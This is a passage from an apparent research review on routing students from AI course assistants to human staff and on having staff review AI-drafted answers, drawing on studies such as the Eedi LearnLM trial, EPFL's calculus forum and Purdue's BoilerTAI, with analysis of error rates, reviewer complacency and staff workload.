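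The Michigan requests were anonymous to reduce this fear, but students still made only 16. There might have been even fewer with names attached, but nobody ran the course both ways to compare. Anonymity would also do little for a student who mainly worries about taking up the instructor's time. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) lists this worry among the reasons students avoid asking people, along with fear of rejection and of appearing incompetent.

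### Trying another AI, or a friend

Students who get a disappointing answer from an AI assistant may look for help elsewhere instead of going to staff. In an experiment with AI teaching assistants for programming, *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), 20 of 132 students turned to another chatbot. Their most common complaint was that the assigned one gave too little support or was too rigid. One student described a chatbot that kept answering questions with more questions. Students can also search online or ask friends, which computing students in *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) ranked ahead of generative AI as sources of help.

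A low number of escalations may be harmless. The Michigan students received 130 unhelpful hints that they didn't escalate, and most of the class still got full marks. Some probably found the answer in the lecture videos or tried again and succeeded.

Students can also keep trying without making progress. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 309 campus students who sent an AI tutor 142,526 messages, about 460 each, during an online cybersecurity course. In some conversations, students repeatedly submitted code and error messages. In others, they asked specific questions and directed the work themselves. Students completed fewer challenges after the first kind of conversation, and the gap grew from under 1% on introductory material to 14.3% on the most advanced. The repeated submissions didn't necessarily cause the failures, since weaker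 students may have been more likely to work that way. But a long run of pasted errors on a hard exercise would still be a sensible time to offer help from a person.

### Not noticing that the answer is wrong

A student who believes a wrong answer has no reason to escalate it. An earlier run of the Michigan course shows how often this might happen. For *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, Phung, Wu and colleagues (2025) had two experienced Python teachers assess 139 hints that students had rated.

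| | Experts rated it high-quality | Experts rated it low-quality |
|---|---|---|
| Student rated it helpful | 68 | 11 |
| Student rated it unhelpful | 37 | 23 |

Students rated 11 of the 34 low-quality hints helpful. Most of the 11 were partly incorrect, and the researchers think students may have fixed their bugs using the parts that were right, which would make some of these ratings fair. By contrast, learners in the online experiment from Stevens Institute of Technology seldom reported the errors that researchers had planted in a statistics chatbot. Students can't test an explanation of a statistical concept by running it, as they can with code.

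Students also disliked 37 good hints. In ten cases, the student seemed to want more detail than the teachers thought wise to give. In eight, the hint addressed a real bug but not the one that worried the student, and in four it repeated an earlier hint. Asking for a person in these cases can be reasonable, so staff should not treat an escalation as a report that the AI was wrong.

Students may be more likely to ask for the instructor when they notice that the AI is wrong. The nine students in the later Michigan run escalated seven of the 13 hints they disliked for being incorrect, compared with nine of the other 33 hints they disliked. Phung and colleagues suggest that a wrong hint convinces students that the problem is beyond the AI. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six, so a larger study is needed to test the idea.

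### Students trust people more

Students seem to hold back from asking staff for reasons other than distrust. After a semester of using the assistant, students in the South Korean course rated human instructors 4.38 out of 5 for trustworthiness and the assistant 3.51. In a survey of 330 students for *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), 42% preferred a human tutor, 3.6% preferred an AI, and the rest would accept either. Students can evidently trust a person more and still ask the AI first because it is quicker and less embarrassing.

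This trust makes the nine poor replies in Michigan more worrying. A student who has rejected an AI hint may accept whatever the instructor writes next, including a mistake. Poor replies could also discourage later requests. According to research reviewed in *Who Should I Help Next?*, the only factor that consistently affected students' use of office hours at a large public university was how much they valued staff feedback.

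Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked students what they disliked about AI tools in their courses and how to improve them. Only 3% of the 1,157 students who commented asked for continued human support. But these students still had their instructors, and their exams were mostly in person, so the result is weak evidence about online courses in which AI is the main source of help.

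### Where to put the button

None of this research compared two designs for an escalation button. The recommendations that follow are therefore inferences, some with better support than others.

The button for requesting a person should be next to every answer from the start. Michigan's students had to rate a hint unhelpful before they could ask, which shut out anyone who found a hint partly useful but was still stuck. That rule would also shut out a student who rated a hint helpful and discovered an hour later that it was wrong.

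A more visible button will bring more requests. At 17.8 minutes each, the 16 Michigan requests took the instructor less than five hours. If students had escalated all 146 unhelpful hints, the replies would have taken about 43 hours, or 11 hours a week. Staff should do this calculation with their own figures before they move the button.

Courses could limit the load on instructors by offering a second AI attempt that uses the student's explanation of what was wrong with the first. In the earlier Michigan study, Phung and colleagues revised the hint process for 16 cases in which a hint had overlooked the student's concern, previous requests or progress. All 16 new hints met a broader set of quality criteria. However, the researchers had based both the changes and the criteria on these same cases, so new cases would be a harder test. Students should always be able to skip the second attempt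 and go straight to the instructor.

Since only nine of 82 students used the button, staff might also approach students. *TeachNow* (2024) describes a system that does this in massive online courses. When a volunteer teacher has 20 minutes free, the software finds students who are working on an assignment and offers them live help, one at a time, until one accepts. The student doesn't have to write a request, find a time or join a queue.

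It is less clear whether help works better when staff offer it than when students ask. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) examined a school mathematics platform where some human tutors approached pupils and others waited for them to ask. Pupils spent more time on the platform with either kind of tutor than with AI alone, with no reliable difference between the two approaches. In the full sample, pupils whose tutors waited gained more in skill, but a narrower comparison found no clear difference. Approaching students is probably most useful for those who would never have asked.

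### What the instructor should see

The Michigan instructor said that the information in the initial request was "really helpful", which may be the most useful design lesson from the course. Students often describe their problems poorly. In an earlier study that Gao and colleagues summarise, most requests for office hours lacked enough detail, even though the form asked students what they were working on, where they were stuck and what they had tried.

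The software should therefore collect whatever it can without asking the student. This includes the exercise, current code, output and earlier hints for a programming question, or the conversation and the passages the AI used for a question about the reading. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* found a similar problem with AI help, as students often had to describe their situation at length if the chatbot couldn't see the exercise they were working on.

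The student should still have to answer one short question, such as "What are you still stuck on?", because the code alone may not show where they are stuck, as in the airline example.

A private chat with the AI may contain things that a student would rather not show an instructor, so the student should be able to see exactly what will be sent and remove parts of it. Staff might also want the AI's answer hidden until they have made their own diagnosis, in case a wrong answer misleads them. Nobody has tested this, but revealing the answer would take one click.

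### Waiting times

Writing replies took up only about 2% of the average wait in Michigan. Writing twice as fast would have saved students about nine minutes, so opening requests sooner is the way to shorten the wait. If requests arrived evenly around the clock and somebody checked them at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., they would wait an average of six hours to be opened. With three checks spaced eight hours apart, the average would be four hours. A teaching team spread across time zones could manage this without anyone working at night.

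The stated waiting time should be one that staff nearly always meet. Michigan's notice said up to 24 hours, and only one of the 16 replies took longer than a day. An average would be a poor promise, because many students would wait longer. It would be better to use the time within which staff answered nine out of ten past requests, and to state it as something students can plan around, such as "by noon tomorrow". Students with a midnight deadline would then know immediately to look for help elsewhere.

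Paper's *Live Help*, a commercial tutoring service, shows students an estimated wait when demand is high. They can start typing their question while they wait, and a sound alerts them when the tutor arrives. The company's help page shows that such a display is practical but provides no evidence that it keeps students from leaving. Phung and colleagues propose an indicator of whether an instructor is online, which would be useful if someone is available for much of the day. If it showed "offline" most of the time, it might discourage students from leaving a request.

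Students should also be able to withdraw a request. Four of the 16 Michigan students' problems were solved before the instructor replied, so a quarter of the instructor's work may have gone into answers students no longer needed.

### Anonymity

The main argument for anonymous requests is the 58% in South Korea who had held back from asking. It is a good argument, but if requests are fully anonymous, the instructor can't see that the same student has asked about loops four times, arrange a call, or respond properly if the note mentions an illness. Questions about grades, extensions and personal emergencies can't be anonymous, because staff have to know which student they are about.

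A pseudonym would avoid most of these problems. The instructor would see "Student 14" with that student's earlier requests, and replies would go through the software. Students could choose to give their names, and a designated person could look up a student's name in an emergency. The request page would have to mention this emergency lookup, since students who believed they were fully anonymous would have reason to feel deceived.

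Formality can put students off as well. In *Everyone is new to this* (2021), several students liked online office hours because they could join with the camera off and listen to other people's questions before asking their own. Students seemed less likely to come when instructors required an appointment, so a button for requesting a person should not lead to a booking form.

### After the reply

The Michigan instructor "couldn't tell if there was a way to continue chatting" and never found out whether the replies had helped. Either problem could leave a student stuck. Asking the student one question might have corrected a reply about the wrong bug, and a student who didn't understand an explanation could have said so. A reply should therefore start a conversation, preferably with the same member of staff so that the student doesn't have to explain everything again.

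Even live conversations often fail to solve the problem. After each session in the office hours that Gao and colleagues studied, students could say whether they had finished, could finish alone, needed more help or had made no progress. In 460 of the 1,379 responses (a third), students said they needed more help or had made no progress. Staff who had closed these requests and moved on would not have known that the students were still stuck. Students did not respond after another 813 sessions, so the true share could be quite different.

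*A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020) describes a queue in which a request that a teaching assistant can't resolve returns to its original place, so the student doesn't have to start again at the back. An escalation system could do the same whenever a student answers "no" to "Did this solve your problem?" The reopened request might go to a different member of staff, since the first has already tried.

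If a student doesn't respond, staff need another way to check whether their reply helped. In a programming course, the software can check whether the student's next submission passes the tests. Staff would have reason to write again if it fails or if the student submits nothing within a day or two. A student whose code passes may still have copied the fix without understanding it. In other subjects, an instructor could end the reply with a short practice question on the same point and check the answer.

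## Staff review of AI answers before or after students read them

Escalation works only when a student notices a bad answer and asks for help, and most of the Michigan class never asked. Staff can instead read every answer themselves, before or after the student sees it. The most detailed evidence on reviewing answers before students see them comes from a tutoring platform for schools, and the most detailed on reviewing them afterward comes from a campus course with an online forum. None of the trials and deployments described here took place in a fully online course, and none used both arrangements on the same questions.

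### How tutors supervised LearnLM

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (McKee, Groot and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week trial in which staff reviewed an AI's answers before pupils read them. Google and the school mathematics platform Eedi ran the trial in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The AI was LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching.

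Pupils used Eedi for about an hour a week in their mathematics lessons, answering multiple-choice questions. If they got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 of the pupils saw a pre-written hint about the mistake, and the other 74 entered a chat with a tutor. For each chat, the software chose at random whether the tutor wrote every message or supervised LearnLM. In supervised chats, LearnLM drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it until they were happy to send it as their own. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, handled both kinds of chat, and pupils saw the same screen in both.

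LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged. Including messages with edits of one or two characters raises the share to 76.4%. Most of those small edits removed an emoji, although LearnLM's instructions had asked for a "creative variety of emojis". Half of the 926 edits changed 59 characters or fewer.

LearnLM had an easier task than most course assistants. The platform gave it the question, the correct answer, the option the pupil had chosen and an explanation of the misconception behind that option. Its messages were usually a line long, and if one didn't help, the next could. A forum assistant often has to work out what the student has misunderstood, and has only one long reply to correct it. Forum assistants should not be expected to match LearnLM's approval rate of about three in four.

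### Why tutors changed the drafts

After the trial, the researchers sorted the edits by apparent purpose. An AI model proposed the categories, and researchers and two expert tutors checked them. The largest group, 44.3%, changed the pace of the conversation. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had found the answer. In one case it asked a pupil who was already right to explain why, and the tutor sent a one-sentence explanation instead. All five tutors the researchers interviewed raised this problem, and one described pupils who lost interest in the question altogether.

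Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone. Tutors greeted pupils they had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no information about earlier chats.

The main text of the paper presents pace and tone as the two principal reasons for edits. An appendix shows that a third reason, improving "factual or contextual clarity", was more common than tone and accounted for 33.6% of the edits, or about 310. This category includes edits to vague drafts as well as inaccurate ones. For example, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", and the tutor changed the question to how many students were in the class. Still, about one draft in twelve needed this kind of repair, which is more than the main text suggests.

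Most of these edits fixed teaching that didn't suit the pupil, which a reviewer who checked only the mathematics would have missed. The tutor could often judge better than the model how a pupil was coping, and therefore whether the pupil should keep thinking or move on. But the trial didn't measure whether pupils learned more from the edited messages than they would have from the original drafts.

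### What the 0.1% error rate covers

McKee and colleagues report five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%, and no harmful content. They describe this as an audit of the full set of messages, but by their own account of the method, they counted the approved drafts and had people look for errors only in the 926 that tutors had edited or rewritten.

All five errors were therefore ones a tutor had already changed. Any mistake that a tutor overlooked and approved ended up among the 2,691 drafts that nobody re-examined. Tutors caught at least five errors, but the number they missed is unknown, and the true error rate could be well above 0.1%.

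The errors were easy to overlook, and a tutor running several chats at once could plausibly miss them. One draft said a pupil had given 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Another told a pupil they had chosen "Certain" when they had chosen "Impossible", and a third asked for three numbers when there were two.

The researchers could have estimated the error rate among approved drafts without much work. If someone had reread 300 of those drafts, picked at random, and found no errors, the researchers could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all approved drafts contained an error. Any course that reviews answers before release can run the same check.

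### What pupils learned

The researchers measured three results after each intervention: whether the pupil got the same question right on a second try, got any later question in the unit right, and got the first question of the next unit right. The figures below adjust for pupils' earlier performance.

| Result | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
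| Corrected the mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the next unit's first question right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM did about as well as a tutor alone on the first two results, and both clearly beat the hints. Attention has gone to the third result, where supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of the tutor alone. The paper's abstract gives that figure without its 95% credible interval, which runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. Given the data and the starting assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The researchers put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6%, which is encouraging, but it may have had no advantage.

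That probability may overstate the strength of the evidence. The comparison rests on 704 results from at most 74 pupils, and repeated results from one pupil provide less information than the same number from different pupils. The statistical model, as the paper describes it, adjusts for earlier performance but not for this repetition, so the interval may be too narrow. The analysis also includes only pupils who started the next unit on the same day, which left next-unit results for about 75% of the chats with a tutor alone and about 70% of the supervised ones. That difference may be due to chance, but if slower pupils were more likely to run out of time in supervised chats, the remaining pupils in that group would look slightly better.

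The comparison could also be biased in the other direction. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these in their own chats, the human-only group would have improved too, shrinking the measured difference.

The more serious limitation for a course deciding whether to review answers is that no pupil used LearnLM without a tutor. The trial compared a tutor plus AI with a tutor alone, so it cannot show how much the tutors' review contributed. Pupils might have done just as well with unedited drafts, or the frustrating quarter of messages might have driven many of them away. The trial therefore doesn't prove that an AI tutor works alone or that review is necessary.

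Google made the model and Eedi runs the platform, so both had a stake in a good result, and Google DeepMind's own ethics committee reviewed the protocol. The researchers did publish their instructions to the model, all five errors and the intervals, which lets readers find these weaknesses. They call the trial exploratory and recommend longer ones in which each pupil gets the same kind of help throughout.

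### How much time supervision saved

Tutors liked supervising, and 82% of them chose the ability to support several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. They switched between supervising and tutoring within the same hour, so the researchers could not measure the tutors' speed during the trial and ran a small simulation afterwards.

Six tutors did their normal job while six others played pupils. A new chat opened every minute until the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or a "pupil" saw no activity for more than a minute. At that point, tutors writing their own messages had an average of 2.3 chats open, and those supervising LearnLM had 3.5. The supervised chats lasted longer, however, at 5.1 minutes against 3.9. Tutors could therefore handle 41.2 chats an hour with LearnLM and 35.4 without, a gain of about 16%. At £35.29 an hour for a tutor, the cost per chat falls from £0.997 to £0.861.

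Tutors handled 50% more chats at once but only a sixth more per hour, a saving of about 14 seconds of tutor time per chat. With around eight messages in a typical chat, the tutor had roughly 11 seconds for each one, including reading the pupil's reply. The tutors were working at their limit, with colleagues playing the pupils, and nobody could keep up that pace all day. The simulation is useful mainly as a warning that review before release may save less time than it seems to, since a person still has to follow every conversation.

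### Drafts for staff on university forums

*EduMod-LLM* (Mittal, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff reviewed AI answers before release in a much larger course, a data science course at the University of California, Berkeley, with 1,204 students and 59 staff in spring 2024. Students posting on the course forum could opt in to help from Edison, the university's AI assistant. A teaching assistant then read the question and, if it seemed suitable, asked Edison for a draft, which they could edit and post.

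With Edison, staff therefore still had to read as many questions as before, but they had less to write for those that a person had already judged suitable. This cautious design also makes the system's results look better than they would if it had to answer every question.

The most recent figure comes from a conference demonstration of *Edison 3.0* (Mittal, Khare and colleagues, 2026), where the developers claim that 84% of its responses need minimal or no editing. They don't define "minimal", and if staff still choose which questions to send to Edison, readers can infer little from the figure about the other questions. *Analyzing Pedagogical Quality and Efficiency of LLM Responses with TA Feedback* (Miroyan, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same team's system, then called EdBot, found that most edits were deletions that improved the teaching style, and that staff seldom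 had to fix facts or relevance. The instructor in *Oversight in Action* made the same kind of edit by cutting an unwanted code example.

At Purdue University, staff used a similar tool in four first- and second-year computing courses of about 200 students each. In *BoilerTAI* (Sinha, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), one teaching assistant per course answered forum questions only through the tool for most of the spring 2024 semester. The tool looked for unanswered posts and drafted replies with GPT-4. The teaching assistant could approve a draft, edit it, or ask for another one with code removed, more or less detail, or extra instructions.

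The evaluation consists mostly of a survey of those four people. Three somewhat agreed that they had become more efficient, and one somewhat disagreed. All four thought their answers had improved, but two said they had to correct or substantially change about half of the drafts, and another said most of them. One assistant explained that they used to work out the answer, phrase it for the student and check it, whereas now they only had to check it. That is less work, although checking an answer can be harder for somebody who hasn't worked it out first.

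Sinha and colleagues also state that students received the AI-assisted answers just as favorably as other answers. They based this only on the impression of three of the teaching assistants that students had responded well. They did not survey students, and they deliberately did not tell them that AI was involved. As with the first Jill Watson, students who think a person wrote an answer have little reason to question it. Pupils in the Eedi trial had more reason to do so, because they knew beforehand that their tutors might use AI.

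### Review after release at EPFL

In autumn 2025, the calculus course at EPFL published AI answers before the instructor reviewed them. When a student posted a question on the forum, the assistant's answer appeared almost at once, labelled as AI-generated. The instructor reviewed it within 24 hours and could endorse, edit, comment on or delete it.

By 25 November, 154 of the 610 enrolled students had asked 569 questions. Barghorn and colleagues report that many of the questions came at weekends or just before homework and quiz deadlines, when students most wanted a quick answer and the instructor was often away.

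| Action | Share of answers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed unchanged | 26.3% | 150 |
| Endorsed after an edit | 1.4% | 8 |
| Kept, with a comment added | 27.6% | 157 |
| Deleted | 44.7% | 254 |

The deletion rate is surprisingly high, given that a panel of instructors had judged three quarters of the model's answers fully correct. The instructor explained that most of the deleted answers weren't false, but were typically far too complicated or answered a different question from the one the student meant to ask. The panel had noticed the same weakness before launch, but it only had to give unsuitable answers a low rating, whereas an instructor responsible for the forum has to decide whether students should keep reading them.

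Some answers to live questions were probably also worse than those in the test. Students sent photographs of their notes, which the system could not read at first. During the term the team added a step to convert images to text and wrote separate instructions for each type of question, so the four percentages average over several versions of the assistant. The share of answers the instructor kept also varied from day to day, possibly with the topic.

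### Why the instructor hardly ever edited

Eedi's tutors edited or rewrote a quarter of the AI's drafts, while the EPFL instructor edited about one answer in seventy. The instructor said that repairing a model's answer often took more effort than commenting on it or writing a new one. To fix a page of mathematics, a reviewer has to follow the argument, find the error, and make the correction fit the surrounding notation and steps, whereas a one-line chat message has very little surrounding text to match.

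The two arrangements also give reviewers different choices. A tutor who disliked part of a draft had to change it, since the message would go out under the tutor's name. At EPFL the answer was already public and labelled as the model's, so the instructor could leave it and add the missing assumption in a comment below. Comments were about twenty times as common as edits.

A review screen that offers only "approve" and "edit" pushes staff towards approving mediocre answers, because approving takes one click and editing may take several minutes. "Add a comment" and "replace with my own answer" should be just as easy to reach. Which button staff press is also a poor measure of answer quality if one button takes much less work than the others.

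### What students made of the delay

Barghorn and colleagues received 186 completed student surveys and analysed the 105 from students who had asked about course content. About 70% agreed that immediate answers saved them time, 72% found the answers helpful and 80% wanted a similar arrangement in other courses. Among the 54 who wrote comments, about 30% said they valued getting a quick answer first and the instructor's confirmation later.

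Students also judged the answers much more favorably than their instructor did. Some 81% said that the answers matched their questions well or perfectly, yet the instructor deleted nearly half of the answers, often because they didn't match. Students may have been thinking of the answers still on the forum, or they may have found an answer useful even when the instructor considered it too long. They may also have been unable to tell when an explanation addressed a different difficulty from theirs.

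Students were more divided on trust, with 39% agreeing that they trusted the answers without double-checking them and about 31% disagreeing. If the trusting students asked a proportionate share of the questions, about 100 of the 254 deleted answers went to students inclined not to check. The study did not record how many students had read a deleted answer, used it in their homework, or come back and seen that it was gone.

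Barghorn and colleagues conclude in their ethics statement that there are no potential risks for students, since everyone ends up with an answer that the instructor has verified or written. This overlooks the hours before the instructor's review. A student who asks at 9 p.m. about homework due at midnight will hand it in before then. Students in a hurry get most of the benefit of an immediate answer and most of the harm of an unsuitable one.

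Deleting a wrong answer also does little to correct a student who has already read it. Staff could help more by crossing the answer out, briefly explaining why and notifying the student who asked. A student who had copied the method into their notes would then at least learn that there was a problem with it.

### The work involved in 600 questions

The next table compares the two kinds of review with escalation at the learner's request, using the rates from the Michigan course. It is based on a hypothetical online course that gets 600 questions in a term, about as many as the EPFL forum did, and where reviewing an answer takes three minutes. The three minutes are an assumption, since none of these studies timed reviewers on a forum.

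| Arrangement | Staff time | Wait for a first answer | Poor answers that students see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | 30 hours, plus rewriting | Until somebody reads the draft | Those the reviewer misses |
| Review after release | 30 hours, plus rewriting | Seconds | About 268, for up to a day |
| Escalation only | About 4 hours | Seconds | About 130, of which 116 get no reply from staff |

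Escalation takes little staff time because very few students use it. At Michigan's rates, students would rate about 130 of the 600 answers unhelpful and send 14 of those to a person, who would spend about 18 minutes on each. The other 116 would stay unchanged. The 130 include only answers that students disliked, and without review nobody would know how many answers were bad. The figure of 268 in the row above comes from an instructor's much stricter judgement of different answers in another subject, so comparing it with the 130 doesn't show that escalation produces fewer bad answers.

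Staff review takes the same 30 hours whether it happens before or after students read the answers, because staff read every answer either way. The order affects only who waits, which is every student if staff review first and just those with unsuitable answers if they review afterward.

Thirty hours covers only the reading. Staff also have to write something when a draft is no good, and whether review saves any time overall depends on how often that happens. Let *t* be the minutes it takes to answer a question without AI, *r* the minutes it takes to review a draft, and *d* the share of drafts that staff replace. With review, the average question takes *r* + *dt* minutes. This is less than *t* only if

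*t* > *r* / (1 − *d*)

With three-minute reviews and EPFL's deletion rate, the assistant saves time only if staff would take more than about 5.4 minutes (3 / 0.553) to answer a question themselves. If they would take ten minutes, 600 questions would require 100 hours unaided and about 75 with the assistant. If they would take four minutes, the assistant would raise the total from 40 hours to about 48. With Edison's claimed figure of 84%, and assuming that staff replaced the other 16% entirely, the threshold drops to 3.6 minutes.

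By this measure, it isn't clear that the assistant saved the EPFL instructor any time. Staff answers in earlier years averaged only about 60 words, and a practised instructor might write many of those in less than five minutes. In nearly three-quarters of cases, the instructor had to add to, edit or replace the assistant's answer. Barghorn and colleagues suggest that this arrangement can reduce workload, but they recorded what the instructor did, not how long it took. Students clearly got answers faster, which may be worthwhile even if staff work slightly more. The formula also slightly understates the assistant's benefit, because a reviewer who has just read the question and a failed answer can write a better one more quickly.

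Review takes much more time in some weeks than the term's total suggests. In an earlier run of the calculus course, students posted nearly 700 questions during three weeks of exam preparation. At three minutes per question, reviewing the answers would take about an hour and forty minutes every day, including weekends. A course that promises to check answers within 24 hours needs enough staff to do so in those weeks, when a late correction does the most harm.

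If a second AI model checked answers first, it might hold back a few of the worst, but staff would still have to read the rest. Barghorn and colleagues had a model grade the same test answers that their instructors had graded. Of the 19 answers the instructors considered wrong, the model marked about six as fully correct, even though it had the instructor's own answer to compare them with, which no live system would have. It was even less reliable at judging relevance, the main problem on the forum.

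### Choosing between them

Reviewing answers before students see them suits a new assistant in almost any course. Caltech's guide to Bots++, a forum tool, recommends that first-time users have it send replies to staff to review and post, although it can also answer students directly. Reviewing the first 100 answers would take about five hours, after which staff would know to within about ten percentage points what share they could approve. If they rejected almost half, as happened at EPFL, they would have good reason not to let the assistant post by itself.

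Reviewing answers before students read them also suits questions where a wrong or over-generous answer would do harm and a wait would not, such as those about graded work due next week. Van Mullem and colleagues favour it for programming questions, so that an educator can catch answers that are inaccurate or give away the solution. *Oversight in Action* points out that students on a forum don't usually expect an immediate reply from classmates or the instructor, so an hour's delay matters little there. In a private chat, the same delay would end the conversation. Eedi avoided this by having tutors on call during lessons. An online course whose students log in at all hours has no set lesson times for tutors to cover, and if a draft waits overnight for approval, the student gains little by asking an AI instead of a person.

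For such a course, reviewing answers after release is usually better, on three conditions. Unreviewed answers should carry a plain label ("No member of staff has checked this yet"), students should get a notification when the review is done, and staff should check the queue at least twice a day. Checking twice a day instead of once halves the average time an unsuitable answer stays uncorrected and adds little work. In each session, staff should start with the questions whose deadlines are closest.

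Staff can also review some categories of answer before students read them and others afterwards, as JeepyTA's settings allow. At EPFL, the assistant was good at explanations but poor at giving hints and checking students' work, which made up a third of the test questions. If staff held only the hints and checks, about 200 of every 600 student questions would wait for a person, while explanations would go out immediately and staff would review them later. Staff would spend just as much time reading, but fewer students would see an answer that was likely to be unsuitable.

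Escalation without routine review is easiest to defend when students can test an answer themselves, as they can with a debugging hint, and lose only a few minutes if it fails. It is hard to defend for explanations of theory given to beginners. If a course can spare only ten hours for review instead of thirty, staff could leave debugging hints for students to test and review 200 of the answers that students cannot check.

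## How often reviewers miss mistakes, and what helps

Staff review protects students only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with a draft. No one seems to have measured how often staff miss errors in a fully online course. The closest evidence comes from three campus courses where human teaching assistants handled AI drafts through online tools, and from an online course where students did the reviewing.

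### Why approval is the easy choice

Reviewers can over-rely on AI without being lazy or trusting it much. Suppose one draft in eleven contains a serious error and a proper check takes three minutes. The reviewer then spends 33 minutes for every error found, while other students wait. If the course switches to a better model that makes such an error once in 100 drafts, finding each error takes five hours. Skimming starts to look reasonable, and it usually causes no problems because most drafts are fine. A more accurate AI can therefore make reviewers more likely to miss the errors that remain.

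Reviewers find it harder to doubt a well-written draft. A language model's mistake may come without the signs of hurry, such as a missing step, that often accompany a rushed colleague's mistake. The draft also affects where reviewers look, so someone who has just read a clear explanation of a bug in line 12 will look at line 12 and may never reach the real bug in line 30. Incorrect AI hints may have misled the Michigan instructor in this way.

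### Approval is not accuracy

A high approval rate can mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers are inattentive. Each of the hypothetical reviewers below gets the same 100 drafts, ten of which contain an error.

| Reviewer | Good drafts changed | Errors caught | Drafts approved | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with strong views on style | 20 | 9 | 71 | 1 |
| Careful, relaxed about style | 0 | 9 | 91 | 1 |
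| Inattentive, with strong views on style | 20 | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

The third reviewer looks fairly demanding, rejecting or rewriting a fifth of the drafts, but misses every error. Like this reviewer's approval rate, LearnLM's doesn't measure accuracy. To measure it, someone has to reread a random sample of the approved drafts, preferably without knowing that a colleague approved them.

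### Unedited drafts in a programming lab

*Feasibility Study of Augmenting Teaching Assistants with AI for CS1 Programming Feedback* (Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues, 2025) tested staff review in a graded three-hour lab with 185 students taking an introductory C course at IIT Kanpur, a public university in India. Teaching assistants normally walk round the room, but in the trial, students whose code failed a test pressed a "Get Help" button. On the first of two questions, GPT-4 Turbo answered them directly. On the second, harder question, a teaching assistant replied, either alone or with comments that the model had drafted for particular lines of code. The teaching assistant could approve, edit or delete these comments and add others. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random.

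They then checked the model's feedback on all 115 requests it handled across the two questions. Its precision, roughly the share of its feedback that was correct, was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for teaching assistants working alone. They classed 8.7% of the model's feedback as hallucinated, meaning both wrong and misleading.

AICET's *Codaveri AI-Assisted Feedback*, the research team's project page, reports that teaching assistants added their own comments to 83% of the model's responses, but none deleted anything the model had written and only one edited it. Adding a correct comment below a wrong one is a poor fix, because the student has to work out which to believe. The students rated hallucinated feedback as highly as correct feedback, so they were no safeguard either.

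Ahmed and colleagues call this complacency. They may be right, but only 22 requests, from 16 students, went to a teaching assistant with AI drafts. At a rate of 8.7%, those drafts would have contained about two hallucinations, and a reviewer who normally catches half of all errors would miss both a quarter of the time. A better sign of over-reliance is that the teaching assistants left nearly all the AI's text unchanged, although its feedback averaged 129 words, compared with 13 for colleagues working without AI. The researchers also report that the hybrid arrangement made feedback more accurate and helpful overall, though some invalid AI feedback still reached students.

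Students whose teaching assistants had no AI finished the harder question faster and in fewer attempts. The researchers attribute this to those assistants' short, focused replies, some of which gave the answer away. The share of students who passed every test was similar, at 5 of 13 without AI and 2 of 5 and 4 of 11 in the two groups with it. Final scores didn't differ significantly. Speed in one lab session is a poor measure of learning, because students who are given the answer will finish sooner.

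The larger of the two AI-assisted groups received Socratic drafts, which ask guiding questions. These drafts made the teaching assistants significantly slower than having no draft. A likely reason is that reviewers have to work out where a guiding question leads before they can judge it.

### Better revisions in an economics course

A much larger trial had a more encouraging result. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), 11 teaching assistants commented on essays by 354 students in introductory economics at the University of Michigan. Each teaching assistant used AI suggestions for one of two assignments and worked without them on the other, in random order.

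Their tool, FeedbackWriter, split grading into the items of the marking scheme, such as whether the essay explains that consumers and producers both bear the burden of a tax. For each item, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the requirement and suggested a comment. The tool showed this suggestion next to a comment the instructor had supplied from earlier terms. The feedback box stayed empty until the teaching assistant inserted one of the two comments or typed something else.

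Average scores rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the final one with AI suggestions, and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjustment for first-draft quality and other differences, the AI-assisted essays ended about five percentage points ahead, or roughly two extra items in the marking scheme. Staff spent about as long either way, and quizzes after each assignment showed no significant difference in learning. The gain in essay scores may be overstated, because the AI process that judged the essays for FeedbackWriter also scored them for the trial. Students who followed its hints would score well even where it misapplied the marking scheme.

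The teaching assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and changed 11.3%. Lu and colleagues cite the first figure in support of using the AI's scores, but the teaching assistants could see the AI's judgements while making their own, so the agreement isn't independent. An expert who rated 60 of the essays disagreed with the AI on 15.4% of items. If that rate held for all the essays, the teaching assistants left at least 4.1% of the judgements wrong, or more than a quarter of the AI's errors, even if every change they made was right. This estimate is rough because it relies on one expert and a small sample.

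Staff found it much easier to spot the AI's error when it wrongly said that a requirement was missing, because they looked for it in the essay and found it. They had less reason to look when the AI wrongly said that the student had met a requirement. One of them preferred a strict AI for this reason: "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." On a course forum, the equivalent is a draft that confirms a student's wrong solution, so reviewers should read confirmations with particular care.

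### Drafts that exposed staff errors

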